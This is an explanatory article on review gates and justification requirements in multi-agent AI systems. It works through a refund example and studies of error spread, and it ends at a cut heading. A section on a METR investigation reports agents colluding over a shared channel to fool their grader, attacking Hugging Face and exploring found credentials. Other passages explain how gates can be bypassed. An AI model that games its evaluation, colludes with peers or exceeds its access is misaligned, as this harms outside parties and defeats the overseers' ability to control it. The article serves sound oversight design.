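# Review checkpoints and justification requirements in multi-agent AI systems

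## What are review checkpoints and justification requirements?

Review checkpoints and justification requirements are controls on AI systems in which several agents pass work to one another. A review checkpoint, or gate, is a point where a proposed action waits until a reviewer allows or refuses it. The reviewer may be a person, a language model or fixed program code. A justification requirement is a rule that an agent must supply reasons or evidence before its action can proceed. A system can use either control alone or combine them, so that the reviewer reads the reasons the agent has submitted.

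An agent may treat another agent's result as settled and build on it. If it does, a mistake or an unauthorised step early in the chain becomes the basis for all later work. Review checkpoints and justification requirements both address this weakness.

### A refund handled by three agents

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it, which engineers call the harness, feeds it information, reads its output and carries out the actions it requests. The harness does this through tools, which OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes as connections to the interfaces of other applications. A tool might look up an order or move money. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool. A handoff is the passing of a task, a result or a permission from one agent to another. According to OpenAI, agents built with its kit make handoffs through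 tool calls, so a support agent passes a customer on by calling `transfer_to_refund_agent`.

A customer buys an €80 kettle and a €40 toaster in one order, and the toaster arrives broken. The customer writes to the shop that "my order arrived broken" and asks for a refund.

Three agents handle the message. A planner splits the job into two parts, working out what the shop owes and paying it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) catalogues this common division of labour as Plan-and-Execute. A specialist, whose instructions contain the refund policy, accepts what the customer says without checking it and recommends a refund of €120. An executor with access to the payment tool receives that recommendation and calls the tool with the amount 120.

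Without a gate, the harness runs the call and the shop pays €80 it did not owe. The executor followed its instructions, but it never received the sentence that would have raised the doubt.

### The basic loop

A review checkpoint is possible because there is an interval between the model producing text and the harness acting on it. *Mnemosyne* (2026) sets out a division of roles for AI-generated workflows in which the model only makes proposals, and the surrounding software admits and commits them. Until a proposal is committed, the system can discard it without consequences.

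*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a checking system that divides the interval into four stages. The stages apply to the refund as follows.

1. Propose. The executor drafts a call: pay €120 on this order.
2. Trigger. The harness decides whether this draft needs a check at all. JevAct checks calls that change something, such as a booking or a cancellation, and it checks messages in which the agent gives up or transfers the customer to a human. Looking up an order changes nothing, so that call runs at once.
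3. Check. The reviewer compares the draft with the policy and the facts. JevAct splits this work by where the facts lie. Program code handles whatever the tool records can establish, such as prices and dates. A separate model answers fixed yes/no questions that depend on the conversation, for instance whether the customer asked for this action.
4. Commit, revise or stop. If the draft passes, the harness runs it. If it fails, JevAct discards it and returns a note on what was wrong, and the executor drafts again with the note in view. A system can also end the matter there and pay nothing.

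When the reviewer is a person, the review loop must be able to wait a long time for an answer, perhaps until the next morning. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works. Instead of executing the tool, the run records an interruption and returns the pending request with a saved state. The application that started the run approves or rejects the request, and the same run then resumes from the saved state.

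Besides approving an action, the reviewer can limit, redirect or block it. If it notices that only the toaster was broken, it can cut the refund to €40 and let the payment go through. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for another widely available agent kit, calls this an edit. It advises keeping edits small, because a heavily altered call may lead the model to reconsider and run the tool again, which could mean paying a refund twice. If the account has claimed four refunds this month, the reviewer can redirect the case to a fraud agent or a member of staff before any money moves. It can block the refund if, for example, the customer wrote a year after delivery and the policy allows thirty days.

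### Checks that bind and checks that do not

People use "review" for arrangements that vary widely in how binding they are. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, sorts them by who checks the work and whether the work can continue regardless.

In self-checking, the agent examines its own output. The specialist rereads its recommendation, finds that it follows from "my order arrived broken", and confirms the €120 refund, repeating the misreading that caused the error. Self-checking improves when the agent has to look at the work in a different form. Meiklejohn's example is the coding tool Cursor, which writes the code for a web page and then inspects a screenshot of the result. In the refund case, the specialist could add up the prices of the items reported broken, which would at least require it to identify those items.

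A separate reviewer can catch what the author missed. But if its verdict is only advice, the executor may read "the kettle seems to be fine" and still pay €120. A gate, in the strict sense, blocks the work until the reviewer approves it. Meiklejohn ranks this arrangement as the strongest, but only for enforcement, since a gate also reliably enforces the mistakes of a poor reviewer.

Whether a check is a gate in this strict sense depends on details that a diagram of the system will not show. One is which component holds the credentials needed to act. *Guarded Commits* (2026) argues that when agents submit changes to software, the credential for merging a change has to sit with a component that verifies the approval, since an agent that can call the merge function directly can bypass the gate. Similarly, if the shop's executor holds the payment password, the gate works only as long as the executor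 follows the rule. Another detail is what happens after repeated failure. JevAct's check on changes allows two revisions, and the next draft after that goes through unchecked, so that the check can never block the agent permanently. That may be a sensible trade-off for booking flights, but it means the check cannot stop an agent that keeps resubmitting a change.

A third detail is what triggers a review. LangChain lets developers attach a condition to a tool so that, for example, only refunds above €50 wait for a person. The software checks the condition again when the run resumes. If the condition is no longer met, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection.

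*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three patterns of human oversight, which differ in when a person steps in. With approval before the action, the €120 stays in the shop's account until someone agrees. With review after the action, a person inspects the result once the agent has acted, which is tolerable only if the shop can still cancel the transfer. With escalation, the agents work alone until a warning sign appears, such as an irreversible step, sensitive data or low confidence, and then stop to ask. Escalation saves a great deal of reviewing, but it only catches problems that trigger a warning sign, and an executor paying €120 on a €120 order would trigger very few.

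### What counts as a justification

Suppose the shop requires the specialist to justify its recommendation. The requirement can take three forms, which differ in how much the reviewer has to take on trust.

The loosest justification requirement is free text. The specialist writes, "Customer reports that the order arrived damaged. Policy allows a full refund within 30 days." Both sentences are accurate, but the recommendation is still wrong. A fluent explanation like this gives the reviewer very little to test.

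A structured record replaces the paragraph with fixed fields for the order number, items, amount, policy clause, and who authorised what. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a strict version called a Justification Proof, which must exist before the agent receives any authority to act. It contains the exact change, a snapshot of the situation, the policy basis, a risk assessment, and the outer limits of what an approval would permit. The proposal explicitly excludes natural-language explanations because they can persuade without being verifiable. For systems with several agents, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that a record should include the whole chain of delegation, because the last agent's name does not reveal on whose behalf it acted. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) also keeps other agents'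 dissenting views in the record. In the refund, the specialist would have had difficulty filling in a "damaged items" field from the customer's message, and much of the form's value comes from that difficulty. But the specialist could still enter "kettle, toaster", which would make the record false even though it was complete and well formed.

The third form is evidence that the reviewer can check without trusting the agent. For example, the reviewer fetches the order from the shop's database or looks at the customer's photograph of the broken toaster. Khosravi and Huo (2026) build a system on this principle in *PRIME*. The system fixes in advance which evidence can justify which conclusion. A separate program records the result of each check and refuses any conclusion that the results do not support. In the model that *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) takes from older institutions,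 the agent itself finds out what evidence an act requires and assembles it before acting, but it cannot substitute its own word for that evidence.

Checkable evidence also has limits. Khosravi and Huo guarantee that the system reaches the strongest supported conclusion, but they assume that the requirements are correct and that exact checks are available at known locations. Many refund disputes meet neither condition, such as those over whether a scratch counts as damage, which a database lookup can't settle.

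### Why somebody must be able to say no

Scholars of government have long asked when having to give reasons restrains anyone. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes consequences in the definition, though some scholars would not, because without them the actor is merely supplying information. Consequences need not be punishments; a forum's power to block or amend a decision also counts.

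If a shop requires the specialist to write down its reasons but only logs them before paying, any text satisfies the rule. "Customer asked for a refund" works as well as a careful analysis, and the shop pays the €120 either way. A justification requirement constrains the outcome only to the extent that some justifications would be rejected, which requires a reviewer with the power to reject them.

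One reply is that even a review long after the event can shape conduct, because, as Bovens observes, actors anticipate bad verdicts and adjust beforehand. This is plausible for an official with a career to protect. It is less so for an agent that keeps no memory from one refund to the next, unless its developers use the bad verdicts to retrain it or rewrite its instructions. Writing out reasons might also change what a model does next, even with no forum present, but that needs to be tested by experiment because it doesn't follow from the definition.

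Bovens's concept of accountability also fits gates imperfectly because it mostly applies after the fact, while a gate applies before an action is taken. His closest case is a minister who has to justify a position to a parliamentary committee before leaving for Brussels, and who may have to change it if the committee is not convinced. He also distinguishes accountability from control, which is broader. For example, a hard limit of €50 on refunds controls the executor without requiring it to give reasons.

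Because an AI agent has no legal personality, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, treat the system as a "proxy actor", whose stated reasons are an account that auditors can trace back to design choices and training data. They acknowledge the dispute over whether such reasons reflect what produced the action, and answer that a forum judges the explanation it receives, not the hidden process behind it. That is a fair answer for an auditor working afterwards, but a reviewer about to release €120 also needs the facts in the explanation to be true.

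### Counting a gate's errors

Suppose the shop's agents propose 1,000 refunds in a week, including 50 that the shop should not pay. Eight hundred of the 1,000 pass through the gate. The other 200 go out as store credit through a tool that nobody connected to the gate.

| Refunds | Proposed | Refused | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, through the gate | 760 | 19 | 741 |
| Bad, through the gate | 40 | 36 | 4 |
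| Acceptable, around the gate | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Bad, around the gate | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Coverage is the share of relevant actions or handoffs that reach a gate, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of bad actions reaching the gate that it lets through, here 4 of 40, or 10%. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions reaching the gate that it refuses, here 19 of 760, or 2.5%. Because acceptable refunds far outnumber bad ones, even this low rate means that 19 of the gate's 55 refusals, about a third, affected customers who were owed their money.

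An attempted violation is a forbidden action that an agent proposes, and a realised violation is one that takes effect. The shop has 50 attempted and 14 realised. When bad actions are as common outside the gate as inside it, the relation is simple:

realised = attempted × (1 − coverage × (1 − miss rate))

With the shop's numbers, that is 50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 14. Ten of those fourteen bad actions were never reviewed, so a perfect reviewer would still leave ten, while the existing reviewer would leave five if it checked every action. The formula's assumption may not hold, though. If an agent tends to look for another route after a refusal, bad actions will concentrate where there is no review.

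Automatic checks can cover less of a chain of agents than they appear to. In OpenAI's kit, input checks run only for the first agent, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. A shop that installed both would check the customer's message and the closing reply, but nothing in between. OpenAI therefore recommends placing the check next to the tool that produces the effect.

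The counts of attempted and realised violations also measure different things. If the gate refuses more bad refunds, realised violations fall even if the agents propose as many as before. Only a fall in attempted violations shows that the agents' behaviour has changed.

### What a designer has to decide

Two systems can both advertise "human approval" or "mandatory justification" and constrain their agents to very different degrees. The difference comes from these choices:

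- Coverage: whether the specialist's recommendation waits for review, or only the payment, or only payments above some amount.
- Strictness: how strong a suspicion has to be before the reviewer refuses, given that fewer misses usually cost more false blocks.
- The kind of reviewer: a clerk, a second language model, or a program that compares amounts with prices.
- What the reviewer sees: the bare amount, the specialist's reasons, or the customer's own message.
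- What the reviewer may decide: yes or no only, or also a smaller refund or a transfer to another agent, and whose verdict prevails when there are several reviewers.
- Which authority record the gate trusts, meaning the stored information on who permitted what. An executor's claim that the specialist approved €120 is weaker than an entry that only the specialist could have made.
- What follows a refusal: another attempt, a person, or the end of the matter, and whether the money moves if the reviewer never answers.

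## How do bad actions spread between agents, and how much can a gate stop?

In the refund example, the specialist's mistake reached one other agent and cost the shop €80. Suppose the shop also had an agent that updates customer records, one that orders replacement stock and one that reports faulty kettles to the manufacturer. Each would have treated "kettle and toaster broken" as fact and acted on it.

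How far a mistake spreads depends partly on how many agents receive the result and partly on whether a reviewer can still recognise the mistake after several agents have reworked that result.

### How an error becomes harder to see

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how easily a reviewer can find an error at each stage of a chain of four agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a short report, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency without seeing the filings. After the researcher finished, Singh and Pawar altered two or three figures per question, most by 15–40%, planting 346 errors across 140 questions.

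In one example, a researcher records Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst uses the wrong number to calculate an 8.3% rise, which a writer attributes to supply-chain disruption. A reviewer approves the report because its parts agree with one another. Anyone looking for the mistake then has to trace the supply-chain explanation back to the percentage, and the percentage back to a figure in a filing.

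The language model GPT-4o checked the text that each agent produced, without access to the filings. A simple program also compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

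Detection drops most at the first handoff, where figures turn into calculations. It barely changes at the last agent, which edits the text but transforms little.

Some of this decline may be harmless. If the writer leaves out a wrong figure, no checker can find it, but it can't mislead a reader either. In a later run of the chain without checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report. But a figure missing from the report may still affect a percentage that was calculated from it. The detection rates can't fully distinguish these hidden errors from errors that are gone.

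Singh and Pawar also tried four other models on the researcher's notes, where the errors are easiest to find. Again without the filings, the weakest model found 51.4% of the errors and the strongest found 87.0%. Three of the four caught nearly every altered percentage. Altered dollar amounts were harder to catch, because a cost that is 13% too high is still plausible for a company of Boeing's size. A more capable model will not necessarily solve this, because the reviewer doesn't have the true figure.

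### What gates between the agents achieved

In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the chain with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared three arrangements. With no check, 60.7% of the planted errors survived. With a checking program only at the end, 58.4% survived. When the same program ran after every handoff and attached a correction for the next agent to use, 16.2% survived. Checking after every handoff also left 96 of 140 reports free of planted errors, compared with 28 for the end check.

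The gates challenged a correct figure in only one of 266 interventions. But in 87 of them, the wrong figure disappeared and the next agent failed to replace it with the right one, and an automated rating of the reports' internal consistency fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers. The end check could record an error but could neither correct the report nor hold it back, so it was not strictly a gate and had almost no way to reduce the survival of errors. The experiment did not test the obvious alternative to early checking, a final gate that could return the report for revision.

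Detection gets worse at later handoffs, but far less steeply than the paper's best-known figures suggest. Those figures are escape probabilities, the share of errors that each gate fails to flag. They are 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. The published confidence intervals imply that each percentage refers to all 346 errors, including those that earlier gates had already removed. Only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text by the third gate, which flagged 10.7% of the original total, or roughly 43% of what was left. In the chain without gates, a very similar program still found 65% of the errors at that stage.

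Flagging an error also did not always stop it. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still present in the analyst's text right after it. Some of those texts may have quoted the wrong figure next to the corrected one, but it seems that the analyst often ignored the note. After the second gate, the share still present fell to 24.6%. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, since wrong figures also dropped out at this stage in the chain without gates. Still, the second gate appears to have helped by repeating corrections that the analyst had not applied, even though it found almost no new errors. Singh and Pawar advise developers to invest in the first gate before any other, but they never ran it alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

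### Spread through whole groups

In a chain, an error passes from one agent to the next, but in many systems several agents read the same message, so a mistake can spread to several agents at once. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for building multi-agent systems, using groups of three or four agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it.

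In five of the six frameworks, every agent did. In the sixth, LangChain, the average was 89.2%. The groups included reviewer agents, but these didn't reliably stop the spread. The test was severe, however, because the experimenters wrote the notice into the first agent's instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust. When they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final result in most settings, but claims that appeared to carry official approval usually did. How likely an agent is to act on bad output therefore depends heavily on how authoritative the output looks.

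How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. Two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, use a supervisor that hands out work and collects the results. An error that started with the supervisor reached every agent. An error that started with a worker reached 9.7% of the agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the supervisor usually did not pass it on.

Xie and colleagues then put gates on the messages. Their software splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence. The settings differ in how they treat claims that the record neither confirms nor contradicts:

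- The lightest setting forwards them with a warning and kept the planted falsehood out of the final result in 89% of runs.
- The middle setting verifies them only if they come from agents whose output many others depend on. It reached 93%.
- The strictest setting verifies all of them and reached 94%, while using nearly twice as much computation per usable result as the middle one.

When each agent was asked to recheck its own output, 32% of runs ended without the falsehood. With the software's blocking switched off, detecting false claims made little difference, as only 3.1% of runs ended without the falsehood, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

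A gate can also score well on limiting spread by blocking so much that the work stops. AGrail, an earlier tool that the experimenters adapted for comparison, judges whole messages instead of single claims. It kept the falsehood out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of its runs produced a result that was both clean and usable.

These were all planted errors. The best-known evidence on ordinary failures is older. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 200 task runs in seven frameworks, using models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation. Verification problems made up 21.3% of the failures identified, with systems stopping too early, checking their work incompletely or not at all, or checking it wrongly. Faulty specifications accounted for 41.8% and poor coordination between agents for 36.9%. Newer models may well fail in different proportions.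 Gates might also prevent more than 21.3% of failures, since a good check might catch the consequences of a bad specification.

### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs events at OpenAI in July 2026, when something other than a mistaken fact spread among agents. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

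OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents at once, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Late on 8 July, one of them posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

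Much of this traffic was about a shared effort to fool the program that the agents believed would judge their work. On 11 July this effort grew into an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Among the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way in.

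The planted figures in the financial reports spread because nobody noticed them, but in this case the agents did notice. They often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Most joined anyway, to get the information and often to help their "peers". This is a problem for any design in which similar agents review one another, because a reviewer from the same group might have recognised the violation just as clearly and still approved it.

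The agents built their own review system. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file or job, post HOLD to make others wait, call STOP, or VETO a proposal. This sometimes worked. When a file disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent hesitated to replace it, announced a countdown, and went ahead when no one vetoed. The owner later thanked it. Another agent wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the group for consent or a veto. Ethical objections stopped the plan.

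At other times the conventions had little effect. One agent announced a high-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and proceeded when none came. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite its HOLD. A third found credentials for an outside service, saw that no HOLD applied, and concluded that it was free to explore whatever they gave access to. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically, but METR found one agent that apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

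None of these devices was strictly a gate, because an action waited only if the agent chose to wait, and silence counted as approval. The rules also protected the group's own projects, so even perfect obedience to every HOLD would not have protected Hugging Face. A gate on the handoffs OpenAI had planned would have covered none of this traffic, because the agents had opened a channel that nobody had designed.

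METR's numbers have two limitations. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on one of the models involved in the incident. The transcripts also come only from agents that used the message board, so the figure of over 90% describes agents already taking part in the group and is weak evidence of what a randomly chosen agent would have done.

### A simple model of spread

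A small calculation, which does not come from any of the experiments, illustrates how these factors combine. Suppose an agent's bad output reaches *k* other agents, and each acts on it with probability *t*, producing bad output of its own. The average number of agents that act on it is *kt*, the spread number, which works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease.

If *k* = 3 and *t* = 0.6, the spread number is 1.8. One bad output leads to 1.8 more at the first step, 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 at the second, and about 19 at the fifth.

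Now add gates with coverage *c* and catch rate *s*, which is one minus the miss rate. A gate stops a given bad handoff with probability *cs*, so the spread number becomes

*kt*(1 − *cs*)

Spread dies out if *kt*(1 − *cs*) is below 1, which requires *cs* to exceed 1 − 1/(*kt*). If the spread number *kt* is 1.8, *cs* must exceed 1 − 1/1.8, or about 0.44.

Experiments with different reviewers have measured catch rates as high as 0.83 and as low as 0.136. At 0.83, gates need to cover about 54% of handoffs to stop the spread. At 0.136, even gates on every handoff would not stop it, because the spread number would only fall from 1.8 to 1.8 × 0.864 = 1.56, which is still above 1.

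Reducing the spread number *R* to just below 1 is a poor target. When *R* is below 1, a single bad output leads on average to *R*/(1 − *R*) further ones before the spread stops, and this average is large when *R* is close to 1.

| Coverage | Catch rate | Spread number | Further bad outputs from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.80 | keeps growing |
| 100% | 0.136 | 1.56 | keeps growing |
| 54% | 0.83 | 0.99 | about 150 |
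| 60% | 0.83 | 0.90 | about 9 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.60 | about 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.31 | about 0.4 |

The model assumes a system large enough for spread to continue, so its threshold is misleading for short chains, where an error can reach the last agent without multiplying. If four agents work in a row and each passes an error to the next with probability 0.9, the spread number is 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. Yet an error that starts with the first agent still reaches the last one 73% of the time.

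Small groups can show the opposite effect, with gates containing an error that could in principle still grow. Xie and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which agents can also drop an error they had adopted. An error grows at first if βρ(*A*) > δ, where β is the chance that a message passes the error on, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(*A*) summarises how the agents are connected. ρ(*A*) equals 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 0 for a one-way chain. In a LangGraph group, the lightest gates cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the strictest cut it to 0.04. In both cases βρ(*A*) stayed above δ, so in principle the error could still grow. But the gates slowed it so much that, by the time the task ended, it had reached only 18% of the agents with the lightest gates and 4% with the strictest, down from 80%.

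### When the gates share a blind spot

The formula makes the strong assumption that each encounter with a gate is an independent chance to catch the error. Suppose instead that the catch rate of 0.83 means every gate catches the same 83% of bad items and misses the same 17%, which are then shared misses. If each agent that builds on an undetectable item produces another undetectable one, these items spread at 1.8 however many gates there are.

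Bad items spread much more when gates share a blind spot than when their catches are independent. If 100 bad items enter a system with full coverage and independent catches, fewer than one is expected at the fifth step. With a shared blind spot, the first gate stops 83 items and the other 17 multiply to about 320. A dashboard would show the same 83% catch rate at the first gate in both systems.

The financial chain offers some evidence that gates can miss the same errors. If its three gates had caught errors independently at their reported rates, together they would have missed about 11%, but they missed 23%. This isn't surprising, since all three ran the same program against the same reference values. Reviewers of different kinds might overlap less, although that depends on how the system combines their verdicts.

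Gate coverage can fail by being uneven in the same way. At OpenAI, the forbidden activity was concentrated on a channel without gates, so high average coverage elsewhere would not have slowed it.

### Where to place the gates

Adding more gates of the same kind does little to stop an item that is invisible to them. Moving a gate earlier can help, because fewer items are invisible at that point. In the financial chain, 68 of the 346 errors were visible to at least one checker in the researcher's notes, but became invisible to both after one or two handoffs and stayed that way. Some of these had probably dropped out of the text. The researcher's notes were the last good place to catch the rest.

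Early gates also have fewer copies to catch, and a gate on the original output has only one. In the example with a spread number of 1.8, an average of 3.24 agents have acted on the output two steps later, and a gate at that point has to catch every copy. If there are three copies and the gate has a 75% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it stops all three only 42% of the time.

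But an early gate can't catch mistakes that later agents make, and checking early takes effort on errors that would have disappeared anyway, as a good number did in the chain without checks. Checking everything early may therefore be wasteful in a large system. One possible compromise is Xie and colleagues' middle setting, which verified uncertain claims only from the most influential agents and did almost as well as the strictest setting.

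Early review also has an advantage partly because the reviewer can still see the source. The program that had the correct figures found 67% of errors in the finished financial report, while GPT-4o, which had no filings, found 51%. Giving a late reviewer the original evidence along with the result reduces the disadvantage of reviewing late.

For the refund, this suggests putting a gate on the specialist's recommendation, where a reviewer can compare "kettle and toaster" with the customer's message and ask which item broke. The gate on the payment should stay, because the executor can make its own mistakes and may do something other than what the first gate approved.

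## Which actions should wait for review, and how strict should the check be?

Besides recommending and paying refunds, the shop's agents look up orders, read the policy, draft replies, update customer records and order replacement toasters. If every step waited for a clerk, the clerk might as well handle the refund alone. A designer therefore has to decide which actions should wait for review, and how much suspicion justifies a refusal.

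### Sorting actions by what they can do

Huang and Zhou describe a common arrangement in which software blocks actions on a forbidden list, immediately runs actions on a harmless list, and sends the rest to a person. They sort actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action) and impact (how much damage it does if it is wrong).

It also matters whether an action crosses a trust boundary, the line between systems the organisation controls and everything outside them. If an agent copies a customer list into the wrong internal folder, someone can delete the copy, but nobody can get the list back once the agent has uploaded it to an unknown website.

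The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the Singapore government agency that oversees the digital sector, includes the example of Dayos, a software firm that sorted its actions this way. Before handing its internal IT help desk to an agent, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

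| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 30% | Changes to accounting codes, failed connections between systems | Finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, putting new software into live use | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in the top row as fully reversible, which seems too generous for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but the person may already have read the salary file, and a later audit can't undo that.

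An action's name can also be a poor guide to its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean`, a command that follows instructions stored in the project to remove temporary files. In one project those instructions delete a folder that the programmer can easily regenerate, but in another they delete the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which will happen.

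The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the working environment and reports the effects to a language model reviewer. Caper keeps the result if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. On a set of 682 programming tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% for the best of six existing systems. Caper in effect makes an action reversible for long enough to judge it. This doesn't work for anything that leaves the isolated environment, so Caper cuts off outbound network access. The method therefore suits file deletions much better than emails or bank transfers.

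### What official guidance asks for

IMDA recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints" and gives four kinds of example:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, including permanent deletions, messages and payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set themselves, such as a maximum purchase price

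The shop's €120 refund is a payment, so it would qualify for review regardless of its size. But IMDA's framework also describes an arrangement in which people approve only payments above a fixed amount, so it allows for a threshold. The framework also suggests that human reviewers may have to write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action.

The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026. It concerns high-impact systems in government and critical infrastructure, according to Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*. The agencies want humans to keep approving high-impact actions, as Digital Watch reports in *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency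 guidance*. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). An organisation that limited its agents to such tasks would seldom need to review high-impact actions, because the agents would rarely propose them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action beforehand. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but *EU Digital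 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) start by asking who can apply a control. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can put gates anywhere. When organisations share a platform under common rules, no single one can put gates everywhere, and on the open internet there is no central authority. Suppose the shop's stock agent buys toasters from a supplier's agent. The shop can hold its own order until a clerk approves it, but it can't put a gate in the supplier's system. This is a strong reason to review actions before they cross a trust boundary, because the shop may have no later chance to stop them.

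### When a review is worth its cost

Terms such as "high-impact" still leave each organisation to decide where the line runs. A calculation of expected costs can help.

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss if it is. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. A reviewer with catch rate *s* prevents *psL* of that. But the review has a cost *r*, and the reviewer also refuses a share *f* of acceptable actions, each at a cost *d*. The review is worthwhile if

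*p·s·L* > *r* + (1 − *p*)·*f·d*

In the shop's earlier figures, 5% of proposed refunds are bad, and the gate catches 90% of those it checks but wrongly refuses 2.5% of the good ones. Suppose a review takes €1 of a clerk's time and a wrong refusal costs €20 in complaints and lost custom. For a possible overpayment of €80, the review prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × €80 = €3.60 and costs €1 + 0.95 × 0.025 × €20, or about €1.48, so the shop should review the refund. The benefit equals the cost at a possible overpayment of about €33, so smaller ones aren't worth reviewing.

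Suppose an agent wants to delete a customer database, and one in 10,000 such requests is wrong. If the loss would be €500,000, a review prevents €45 of expected loss and is clearly worthwhile, even though almost every review will find nothing. If a tested backup reduces the loss to €2,000, the benefit falls to €0.18 and the review no longer pays. Reversibility affects the calculation by reducing *L*.

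In a chain of agents, *L* also has to include the effects of whatever later agents do with a bad result. The specialist's recommendation does the shop no harm until the executor acts on it, so it would never warrant a review if *L* counted only immediate effects.

The rule's weak point is *p*. A shop can estimate *p* for refunds from past mistakes, but for rare disasters it often has to guess, and a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten can reverse the result. The rule also uses an average, which is a poor measure of a loss large enough to close the business, so a review may be justified even when the rule would skip it.

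The same reasoning gives a threshold for strictness. Suppose the reviewer has examined an action and now puts the chance of harm at *q*. Allowing it has an expected cost of *qL*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*d*. The reviewer should refuse if

*q* > *d* / (*L* + *d*)

When a refund puts €80 at stake and wrongly refusing it costs €20, the reviewer should refuse if the chance of harm exceeds 20%. For deleting the database that has no backup, the threshold is 1 in 25,000. A gate that uses the same threshold for both actions will be far too strict for refunds or far too lenient for deletions.

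### How Claude Code's auto mode draws the line

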